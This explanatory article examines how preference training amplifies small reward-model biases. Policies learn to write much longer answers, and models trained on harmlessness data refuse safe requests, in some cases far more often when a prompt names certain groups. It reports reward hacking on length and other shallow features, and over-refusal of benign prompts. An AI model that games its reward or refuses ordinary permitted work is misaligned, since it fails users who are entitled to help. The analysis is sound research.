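A reward model that only slightly favors longer responses can make a policy write answers twice as long. Training moves the policy toward higher scores until the KL penalty outweighs the gain, so a weak penalty allows a large change. PPO lengthened answers on all three helpfulness datasets that Singhal and colleagues tested, and DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the HH-RLHF data. Models from 2026 still often write more than a question needs, but it is less clear how much of this comes from a learned preference for length.

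### Why a weak preference has a large effect

As in the derivation of DPO, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty gives each response y the probability

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model. Suppose that the lengths of the starting model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and that each extra token adds a points to the reward. The probability of a response of length ℓ is then proportional to

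exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2s²) · exp(aℓ/β).

Completing the square turns this into another normal distribution. The standard deviation is still s, but the mean has moved:

new mean = μ + as²/β.

For example, if a is 0.01, a response 20 tokens longer than its rival scores 0.2 points higher, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that it wins 55% of the time, which is a weak preference. But if s is 30 tokens and β is 0.1, the mean length rises by 0.01 × 900 / 0.1 = 90 tokens, or three standard deviations. A response of average length from the new policy is then longer than about 99.9% of the starting model's responses.

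The effect is so large because the formula divides the reward by β. The 0.2-point lead becomes 2 in the exponent, which multiplies the ratio of the longer response's probability to the shorter one's by e², or about 7.4. The penalty offsets only half of the reward gained from length, since a shift of 90 tokens adds 0.9 points of reward and produces a KL divergence of 4.5, which subtracts 0.45 points.

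The spread of lengths affects the shift more than the reward per token does, because the formula squares the spread. If s were 15 tokens instead of 30, the shift would be 22.5 tokens. When the starting model already writes both short and long answers to the same prompt, there are more long answers for training to favor.

The calculation assumes that lengths are normally distributed, that reward rises with length at a constant rate, that nothing else in the reward opposes length, that training reaches the optimum, and that there is no token limit. These assumptions can fail badly, so the formula shows what makes length grow but doesn't forecast how long answers will be. With the β of 0.001 that Anthropic used in 2022, the formula predicts 9,000 extra tokens in the same example, but Anthropic capped responses at 128 tokens.

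Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a version for several features at once. If the reward also adds b points for each unit of a second feature, such as detail, the shift in length becomes

(a · s² + b · c) / β,

where c is the covariance between length and the second feature in the starting model's responses. Length can therefore grow even when a is zero, because the policy seeks detail and detailed answers tend to be long. A policy that becomes wordier in training doesn't by itself prove that its reward model gives credit for length.

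### What PPO did on three helpfulness datasets

Singhal and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter policies against their reward models for WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD, with β at 0.04. They then measured how much of the reward gain remained with length held fixed.

| Dataset | Mean tokens before PPO | Mean tokens after PPO | Gain in reward | Share of gain at fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
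| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 27% |

The last column comes from sorting responses into 20-token bands and comparing average scores before and after training within each band. In a made-up example, short answers score 0 and long answers score 1, both before and after training. If the policy goes from 20% long answers to 80%, its average score rises from 0.2 to 0.8. But neither the short answers nor the long ones have improved, so the share of the gain at fixed length is zero, which is close to the result for WebGPT.

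Training lengthened answers so much that few length bands contained many responses from both before and after, which weakens the WebGPT figure. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with β at 0.12, which kept the average at 120 tokens and made the two sets easier to compare. At fixed length, 15% of the gain remained, so length still accounted for most of it.

The Stack Exchange figure probably understates the effect of length. The experiment limited answers to 256 tokens, and the starting model already averaged 203, so the policy had little room to earn reward by writing more. After training, its average was essentially at the limit.

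These runs also give a rough check on the formula. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points over 130 extra tokens, or about 0.006 points per token, so the 0.01 in the example above is a realistic size. The formula predicts that tripling β will cut the shift to a third, or about 43 tokens, but on WebGPT it fell to 20. On RLCD it didn't fall, and answers averaged 97 tokens with the stronger penalty and 94 with the weaker one. The predictions may be off because training stopped after 200 steps at most, well before an optimum.

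In one published example, the starting model used one sentence about muscle memory to answer a WebGPT question about why adults don't roll out of bed. After PPO, the answer was seven sentences long and added that falling out of bed could be unsafe, that some people may choose to lie still, and that medication might help those who move too much.

Another question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The starting model picked paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the policy correctly picked iron nails and aluminum nails, then spent most of a long paragraph on the options it had rejected. The longer answer was better, but its first few words would have been enough.

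Shen and colleagues give an example from a policy trained with a reward model for both HH-RLHF splits. When asked to use "a stitch in time saves nine" in a sentence, the starting model wrote one sentence containing the saying. After PPO, the policy wrote two sentences, one about fixing problems with a car and another that repeated the saying. The reply grew from 23 words to 35 and followed the request less closely.

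### Training on length alone

If most of the gain in reward comes from length, a reward that measures nothing else might work about as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

The score depends only on an answer's length and is highest at the target, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. An answer half as long as the target scores 0.5.

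AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, a set of 12 automatic judges built on OpenAI models, compared each trained policy's answers with those of its starting model on 500 prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won, with the average length of its answers in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
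| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length-only reward and no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the learned reward and the length-only reward are indistinguishable on all three datasets.

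One objection is that the judges themselves favor length. Saito and colleagues found this bias in GPT-4, one of the models the judges are built on. If the judges do favor length, the length-only policy may have won just by writing more, and its success would reflect a flaw in the test rather than in the reward model.

Singhal and colleagues included the last row of the table to address this. For each prompt, they drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, which adds length without any training. On both WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than the length-only policy's but won less often, with 48% of comparisons to the policy's 56% on WebGPT and 52% to its 64% on RLCD. So extra length alone did not win over the judges on these two datasets. On Stack Exchange, the longest of eight won 57%, about as often as either trained policy, so a preference for length among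 the judges could explain the whole result there.

The control doesn't fully answer the objection. The longest of eight answers may be long because it rambles or repeats itself, and a judge who dislikes length in a rambling answer could still like it in a fluent one.

Without a KL penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were much longer than with it, but they won less often. The win rate was 13 points lower on RLCD and 3 points lower on WebGPT, and the WebGPT drop could be due to chance. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, which the starting model would rarely write, so the policy could approach its target length only by writing more descriptive answers. If so, rewarding length under the penalty made the answers somewhat better as well as longer.

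The comparison between the two rewards is more reliable than the comparison with the starting model, because the same judges scored both. On WebGPT, answers from the learned reward were almost twice as long as those from the length-only reward. If the judges favored length, that would have helped the learned reward, yet its win rate was only two points higher. Training the reward on thousands of human comparisons gave no measurable advantage over rewarding token count alone.

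This conclusion applies to the reward models in the experiment, which were weak, especially on WebGPT. A more accurate reward model should outperform a token count by a wider margin.

### When the reward does not favor length

Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train a policy against a reward model that had learned only from Anthropic's harmless pairs, and whose scores fell slightly as responses got longer. The policy's answers did not get longer. This suggests that PPO itself does not cause longer answers, although many researchers had treated them as a side effect of it before these experiments.

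The formula predicts this, because a negative value of a lowers the mean. The same algorithm lengthened answers when the reward favored longer answers but not when it favored shorter ones, so the reward is the more likely cause. However, Singhal and colleagues published no lengths for this run, so it isn't clear whether the answers became shorter or stayed the same length.

They also noticed that the outputs eventually "started to look strange" and concluded that harmlessness has shallow features of its own. Removing the incentive to write more did not stop the policy from exploiting other incentives.

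### How DPO lengthens answers without a reward model

Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on both splits of HH-RLHF and sampled 256 answers at each of three values of β. The answers grew longer on average as β fell from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.05. They were about twice as long as either the chosen or the rejected responses in the data, even though the chosen responses are only about 4 tokens longer than the rejected ones. The same thing happened with the Reddit summaries.

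Most of the growth in length came early. In a run with β = 0.1, answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. Further training increased the length and the KL divergence but not the win rate. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly learned the feature GPT-4 rewards and then failed to learn subtler ones.

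Singhal and colleagues found that DPO also lengthened answers on their three datasets. Average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. PPO had lengthened answers more on each dataset, especially WebGPT.

Length growth is more surprising in DPO than in PPO, because DPO only adjusts the probabilities of responses already in the data and never scores the policy's own responses.

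But DPO still learns an implicit reward, β · log(policy probability / starting probability), and the policy is by definition the best policy for that reward. If this reward overweights length, the policy will produce longer responses, just as it would after successful training against a separate reward model with the same fault.

The definition also explains why a smaller β makes the policy change more to represent the same preference in the data. To give the longer response a 0.2-point lead, the policy has to change the log of the two responses' relative probability by 0.2/β. With β at 0.5, this multiplies the longer response's probability relative to the shorter one's by 1.5. With β at 0.1 the factor is 7.4, and with β at 0.05 it is 55.

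These changes spread beyond the responses in the data because one set of weights produces every answer. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same chance of stopping after each token. If that chance is 1.25%, its answers average 80 tokens. If training lowers it to 0.625%, they average 160. A drop of less than one percentage point has doubled the average length, and many answers are now longer than anything in the data.

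The DPO loss does little to prevent this. It depends on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so training can lower the probabilities of both as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to responses that no worker compared, including very long ones.

Park and colleagues looked for this problem by scoring two sets of responses with the implicit reward. On the responses in the data, the scores had little or no correlation with length. On responses the trained policy had written, length explained 30–46% of the variation in scores. They concluded that the bias appears mainly outside the training data, as it does when a PPO policy drifts from the responses its reward model was trained on.

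Part of that correlation would appear even in a policy with no preference for length. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, where each term is β times the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. When the policy generates the tokens, this term is positive on average, so longer answers tend to have higher totals. The growth in answer length is therefore stronger evidence of a length problem than the correlation is.

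*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) offers a second explanation, that the problem lies in the loss itself. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks rapidly with length. If every token had a probability of one half, a 100-token response would be about a million times less likely than an 80-token one. Liu, Bai and colleagues show that the loss is more sensitive to changes in the probability of whichever response, chosen or rejected, is less likely. Training therefore concentrates on the longer response. If that is the chosen one, training focuses on making it more likely. If it is the rejected one, training focuses on making it less likely, which does not necessarily make short answers more common.

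This argument is based on how sensitive the loss is to the probabilities, but training changes the model's weights. The weights affect the logarithm of each probability, and the loss is equally sensitive to both logarithms, so the factor of a million cancels out. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the logarithm for a longer response sums over more tokens and can therefore have more influence on the weights.

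An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this weaker version. When they reduced the influence of the longer response's extra tokens, trained models wrote answers 10–40% shorter than with ordinary DPO. They also found that more capable starting models were less sensitive to length during DPO. If that pattern holds more widely, the effect would be weaker in a large model than in the small ones used in the earlier experiments.

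### Verbosity in newer models

The clearest recent evidence comes from prompts that need only a short answer. For *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote 304 such prompts and paired each with the shortest adequate answer. The prompts include closed factual questions, requests for a single line of code, and vague messages that need only a brief request for clarification. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, an older model replied "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added its diameter and other facts.

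For each of 76 models, the researchers counted the characters in each response beyond the minimal answer, took the median for each of three kinds of prompt and averaged the medians. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest score, at 23 extra characters. GPT-5.2 ranked ninth, with 87. The scores varied more than tenfold.

Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer models tended to be slightly wordier, with a correlation of 0.21 between release date and excess length. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.45, so there could be no real trend.

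Excess length also depends heavily on the kind of prompt. GLM-4.7 added a median of 2 characters to one-line coding answers but 139 to replies to vague messages. A single habit of writing more would not produce this difference. Training on human feedback does not inevitably cause wordiness either, since OpenAI also used that method for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Longer tasks show a similar pattern. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), experts' reference answers to legal questions averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words, and only GPT-5.4 mini wrote less than the experts. Most of the extra text was headings, background and step-by-step treatment of undisputed points.

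Models that wrote longer answers in this benchmark tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy, and its answers were among the shortest, at about 990 words. The correlation may therefore exist because more capable models happen to write more, not because correct answers need to be long.

Two other sources report that length is still rising. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared texts generated by models from 2024 and 2026 and found much higher word counts in the 2026 texts. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the average length of output on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The growth for reasoning models is weak evidence of verbosity,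 because extra working can make an answer more accurate.

These measurements don't show why the models write so much. Developers also train models on written examples and on tasks with checkable answers, and either could lengthen responses. To isolate the effect of a reward model, researchers have to compare the length of the same policy's responses before and after training against it.

In a recent measurement of this kind, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with no length penalty. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores several answers to each prompt and favors those that beat the group's average. Over four runs, mean length rose by about 6%, from 192 to 204 tokens, compared with 130% in the WebGPT experiment.

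The smaller rise fits the weaker length correlations in newer reward models, but it could have other causes. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens during training, which left less room for growth than on WebGPT, where answers started at 100 tokens. Meta had also already tuned the starting Llama model to follow instructions, so some lengthening may have happened before the experiment began.

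Verbosity has persisted in deployed models, but the one recent controlled test found that a modern reward model added little to it. Developers could show whether preference training still causes it by publishing answer lengths from before and after that training, on prompts that need only a few words in reply.

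## How a preference for evasion becomes over-refusal

A reward model that only slightly prefers refusals can turn a policy that almost never refuses into one that usually does. This affects safe requests only if the reward model favors refusing those too. Training on HH-RLHF seems to increase refusals of safe requests. Three small models trained on its helpful pairs alone refused about 0.1% of safe test prompts, but with the harmless pairs added they refused 16% to 34%. Current production models refuse few of the same prompts, although some still refuse many harmless questions in sensitive fields. Preference data is only one possible cause of over-refusal.

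### How a small bonus multiplies refusals

Suppose that the starting model refuses a prompt with probability p, that a refusal earns b more points of reward than any other response, and that all other responses score the same. As with length, the optimal policy weights each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β). Refusals get a total weight of p · e^(b/β) and everything else keeps a weight of 1 − p, so the new probability of refusing is

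p · e^(b/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(b/β)).

Training multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^(b/β). If the starting model refuses 2% of the time, the odds are 1 to 49. With b at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148. The odds become 148 to 49, and the policy refuses about 75% of the time. Yet with a lead of 0.5 points, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the refusal in only 62% of comparisons.

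| Bonus for refusing (b) | Refusal preferred in a comparison | Refusals after training (p = 2%, β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 96% |

The effect also depends on how often the starting model refuses. If it refused once in 10,000 responses, a bonus of 0.5 would raise the rate to only 1.5%. Training has more evasion to amplify in a model that already evades many questions.

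### When the bonus applies to safe requests

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. It predicts over-refusal only when the prompt is safe to answer and the reward model scores a refusal above the alternatives.

In *SEAL*'s estimates for a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF, a refusal scored 0.47 points below a harmless answer that helped the person, but 0.61 points above a harmless answer that did not. With β at 0.1, the first gap would cut refusals from 2% to about 0.02%, while the second would raise them from 2% to about 90%. A weak model that seldom writes a helpful answer is therefore more likely to end up refusing safe requests.

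The bonus may also depend on the kind of request. Bai and colleagues suggested that a reward model trained on both helpful and harmless pairs may in effect classify the request first, then score the response accordingly. They tested mixtures ranging from all helpful to all harmless pairs. Models trained only on harmless pairs did significantly worse than chance on helpful ones, so what they had learned about harmful requests carried over wrongly to ordinary ones. Models trained on a mixture could do well on both. Larger models were less sensitive to the proportions, possibly because they were better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

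If this account is right, over-refusal comes from requests that the reward model misclassifies. Suppose it treats 10% of safe prompts as harmful and gives refusals a 0.5-point bonus on those. The policy would refuse 75% of them and hardly any other safe prompts, for an overall rate of only about 7.5%. But someone who often asked about the affected topics would be refused most of the time.

### Anthropic's early assistants

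Early in Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. They often recommended therapy or professional help when a person expressed any displeasure. This stock response avoids the request, though it is not a refusal in the narrow sense.

Bai and colleagues concluded that the problem arose because they had over-optimized harmlessness and probably under-optimized helpfulness. During training, the policy's scores on red-teaming prompts rose to the upper end of the range of reward model scores for responses in the comparison data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts stayed well within the usual range.

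"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" suggests that its policy refused too often because refusing is easier to learn than helping. A response like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, so the policy only has to learn which requests are harmful. Helping people with recipes, essays and travel plans takes many more skills. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

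Collecting more harmlessness comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed over-refusal. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. A model could not learn this from their data because each conversation continued from the more harmful response.

Suppose a worker asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and one response names an app while the other is "I don't know". The worker picks the first as more harmful, so "I don't know" becomes the chosen response. The worker then asks how to set up the app. The model generates both new responses from a conversation in which the assistant has already agreed to help, so neither is likely to be a thoughtful objection.

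Even when a good explanation appeared, workers had no clear reason to call a bare refusal more harmful, and Anthropic dropped comparisons that were nearly tied. The reward model therefore had few examples showing that an explanation should score higher than a bare refusal.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al.) reports that, after one objectionable question, the earlier assistant could get stuck giving evasive responses for the rest of the conversation. The data may have contributed, since a reward model could learn to treat earlier harmful text as a sign that the next request is harmful too.

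### Harmlessness ratings that fell during training

For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic had workers compare models at different points in training and converted their choices into Elo scores, where only the differences between scores matter. When workers were told, under a newer instruction, to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, the harmlessness score of the model trained on both helpful and harmless human feedback fell late in training.

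Bai and colleagues suspected that the rating of the model trained on both kinds of feedback fell because the model was becoming more evasive, not more harmful. The rating of a second model, trained only for helpfulness, also fell, but they suspected that this model had become more willing to help with dangerous tasks, such as making anthrax.

Anthropic also measured harm separately, using a model it had trained on ratings from earlier red-teaming to predict how harmful a conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4. By this measure, the helpfulness-only model became more harmful during training, while the model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness feedback became less harmful. The second model's falling rating therefore probably reflected the workers' dislike of evasion, not an increase in harm.

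This evidence is indirect because Bai and colleagues did not report how many responses were evasive at each stage. They also hired the workers for these comparisons through a different company from most of the earlier workers, so differences from the first project's ratings may reflect different people as well as different instructions. The decline within a single training run is more informative because the same instructions applied throughout.

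### Adding the harmless pairs to three small models

Chehbouni and colleagues tested the effect of the harmless pairs more directly by training GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B with DPO, once on the helpful split alone and once on all of HH-RLHF. They chose older models that lacked extensive safety training, so any new refusals probably came from the dataset.

Each model then answered every prompt in XSTest 25 times. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts contain words that sound dangerous, such as "terminating" in a question about a contract.

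| Model | Safe prompts refused, helpful data only | Safe prompts refused, all data | Unsafe prompts refused, helpful data only | Unsafe prompts refused, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 34% | 0.1% | 61% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16% | 1.4% | 44% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26% | 1.0% | 63% |

The models learned from the harmless pairs to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones to some extent, since all three refused the unsafe prompts much more often. But GPT-2 still refused a third of the safe prompts and answered more than a third of the unsafe ones.

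Chehbouni and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so the counts include replies like "I'm sorry, I don't understand". Pythia trained on all the data replied to a question about how to terminate a contract with a statement that it did not understand and a request to rephrase. GPT-2 gave nearly the same reply to an unsafe question about "liquidating" a group of people. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs from GPT-2 trained on all the data and in 0.1% after training on helpful pairs alone.

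For the person asking about a contract, a false claim of confusion is as useless as an explicit refusal, but the two may have different causes. A model that claims to be confused may be copying the many failed answers among the chosen responses, without having learned to treat the request as dangerous.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the increase came from the comparisons, because each model imitated the chosen responses before DPO. About 56% of the chosen harmless responses either failed to answer or declined acceptably, so a model that only reproduced this mix could refuse unsafe prompts about as often as these three models did.

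The comparisons alone could also have caused the increase. According to the formula, raising refusals from 0.1% to 34% with β at 0.1 requires a bonus of about 0.6 points for refusing, equivalent to preferring the refusal in 65% of comparisons. If imitation had already raised the rate before DPO began, a smaller bonus would be enough. Measuring the refusal rate after imitation and again after DPO would separate the two effects.

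### Which groups the refusals affected

Safe prompts drew far more refusals when they mentioned some groups than when they mentioned others. Chehbouni and colleagues took 25 safe and 25 unsafe XSTest prompts about discrimination and inserted each of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young", into them. GPT-2 trained on all the data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older".

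The safe prompts are nonsensical questions about discrimination that differ only in the identity term, so their oddness can't explain a gap of 72 percentage points between groups. It may still sometimes be reasonable for a model to respond that it doesn't understand the question.

The gap seems to reflect the training data. Terms such as "old", "young" and "American" are relatively common in the helpful split, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless one. A model could therefore learn to treat mentions of certain groups as a sign of a harmful request.

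Chehbouni and colleagues removed every pair whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms, about 4% of the training data, and retrained the models. GPT-2's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23%, and OPT's fell from 26% to 21%, but Pythia's rose from 16% to 17%. Refusals of prompts containing identity terms fell for almost every term tested.

This supports the explanation for two of the models, but the filtering also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three, by 12 points for GPT-2, 5 for Pythia and 3 for OPT. Some of the removed pairs had probably taught the models to recognize genuine abuse.

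### Harmless phrases that trigger refusals

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of this problem. A harmful request usually contains harmless parts as well. In a request for help making a fake testimonial video with paid actors, "can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless. Training a model to refuse the whole request can teach it to associate these parts with refusal. The paper calls such parts refusal triggers.

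Researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from training requests while changing as little else as possible. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open it legally and retrieve them. They then took a version of Llama 3 8B that had been modified to refuse very little and fine-tuned it on the original harmful requests paired with refusals.

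The model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before training and all of them afterward. When the researchers gave 80% of the training weight to ordinary instructions with helpful answers, it still refused 71%. The rate was 45% for looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details, so refusals became less common as safe requests grew less similar to the harmful ones.

The same pattern appeared inside another Llama model after similar training. The researchers compared the numbers the model computed while reading each request. These numbers were closer to those for the triggers when the model refused an ordinary request than when it answered one.

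*Discern Truth from Falsehood (2026)* explains that a training step on one prompt also changes the model's responses to other prompts, especially those the model represents similarly. Repeatedly training a model to refuse toxic prompts can therefore make it refuse prompts that only seem toxic, and even normal ones. In the paper's fine-tuning of a small Qwen model, the probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle stages.

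In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, refusal spread so far that Llama went from refusing no grade-school math problems to refusing 96%, even with about 22,000 ordinary instructions in the training mixture. When they replaced these instructions with just 248 safe examples built from the triggers, the model refused 1%. This suggests that the model had lacked safe examples resembling the harmful requests, not safe examples in general.

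Xue and colleagues produced over-refusal without preference pairs, mostly by training models to imitate refusals. In another experiment, they used PPO with a rule that checked whether a response was harmful, and refusals of safe prompts from a difficult over-refusal test rose from 17% to 98%. Refusals of math problems stayed at zero, so the effect extended to safe requests that looked harmful but not to all requests. A reward model trained on harmless pairs could learn the same associations.

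### Over-refusal in recent models

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured refusals in 21 open-weight models, most from earlier generations. A language model judged whether each response refused, complied safely or complied unsafely, and evading the prompt counted as refusing. The table gives results on OR-Bench, a large set of safe prompts that look dangerous, with a smaller set of toxic prompts for comparison.

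| Model | Safe prompts refused | Toxic prompts with an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so a model can refuse harmful requests without refusing many safe ones.

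Individual words seem to trigger some refusals. When asked how to kill (stop) a Python process, Llama-2 refused to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process". Identity terms had a similar effect. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 9% across the whole test. These gaps are much smaller than those Chehbouni and colleagues found in GPT-2, though the prompts differed.

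The audit's XSTest rates appear too low. They match whole numbers of refusals divided by all 450 prompts, but only 250 of the prompts are safe. Dividing by 250 instead would raise Llama-2-7B's rate from 9.8% to 17.6%.

Production models now do much better on XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six of them in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They refused between one and seven of the 250 safe XSTest prompts (0.4% to 2.8%), but 15% to 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection of safe prompts that look harmful. Developers may therefore have dealt with the kind of prompt in XSTest without eliminating over-refusal.

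Developers' own tests can give even lower figures. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests. The rate for Opus 4.5 was 0.23%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's results. Those refusals mostly involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

A model with a low average refusal rate can still refuse often in one field. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused the benign prompts in 92% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42%. These rates come from only 12 prompts tried five times each, so they may not represent biology as a whole, but they are hundreds of times higher than the rates in Anthropic's general tests of other Claude models. Misclassified requests, as in the illustration, would produce this pattern, but so would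 a deliberate decision to be cautious about biology.

### How far preference data is responsible

HH-RLHF clearly caused most of the refusals of safe prompts in the three small models, since the version of each model trained only on helpful pairs almost never refused. For current models, the evidence suggests that these refusals come from training after pretraining, but it can't show how much preference data contributes.

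*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. The starting models almost never refused. The trained versions resisted more attacks but refused more benign prompts. This training can include written examples of refusals as well as preference pairs, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Al Hasan and Biswas also point to this later training, arguing that refusal rates vary less within model families than between them. But within the Llama family, their own results show the rate on OR-Bench falling from 11.1% for Llama-3-8B to 0.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. The two models differ in size as well as training, so we can't attribute the drop to better data alone, but it does show that a family's early over-refusal need not persist.

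Preference data can also make refusals less common. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers used DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Refusals of harmful prompts fell by 7 to 9 percentage points on average. The formula covers this case with a negative b, which lowers the refusal rate. Whether preference training produces over-refusal depends on which responses people preferred for which kinds of request.

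Some refusals come from classifiers, separate models that can block a request or a response, rather than from the policy. Anthropic says the classifiers for its Fable 5.1 model will continue to block some benign or borderline uses because it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity. Such a block may look like over-refusal to the user, but changing the preference data would not remove it.

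## Removing the shortcuts, and what replaces them

Developers can make a reward model much less sensitive to length, and policies trained against the corrected model usually write shorter answers. The correction often makes the reward model less accurate on pairs in which people chose the longer response, and it can push the policy toward another fault, such as overconfidence. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on helpfulness data or on mixed data. Shorter responses already tend to win harmlessness comparisons, so a length penalty there would give short refusals a further advantage. To discourage evasion, developers reward explanations and safe partial answers over bare refusals.

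### Balancing the training pairs

The most direct remedy is to remove the length pattern from the data. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the size of their length difference, in bins of 10 tokens, and balanced each bin so that the longer and shorter responses were chosen equally often. For example, if the chosen response was about 20 tokens longer in 500 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 400, they would drop 100 of the 500. A rule that always picks the longer response is then right only half the time on the training data.

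They tried two other changes. The first was to train only on pairs for which an earlier reward model had low confidence. The second was to add 25% more pairs, each comparing a response to the prompt with a response to a different prompt, and to label the relevant one as chosen. The relevant response was one that people had originally rejected, and the irrelevant response was one that they had chosen. Because chosen responses are longer on average, the shorter response was labeled as chosen in many of the added pairs.

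The table gives each reward model's accuracy, with the correlation between length and score in brackets.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| Unsure pairs only | 58.8% (0.67) | 59.5% (0.31) | 77.2% (0.57) |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

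On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. Some loss was inevitable because the test pairs were still unbalanced, and a model that ignores length can't benefit from the length rule, which scores 55.7% on them. But accuracy this close to chance suggests that the model had learned little besides length.

Balancing worked better on Stack Exchange, where the reward model could still learn a usable signal. A policy trained against this reward model averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for ordinary PPO and 203 before training, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. On RLCD, the equivalent policy won only 44%.

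Adding mismatched pairs was the only change that weakened the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. But its effect on policies was inconsistent. On WebGPT, it cut answers from 230 tokens to 139 with almost no change in quality (a 49% win rate), while on RLCD it made them longer and worse.

### Rewriting responses to separate length from content

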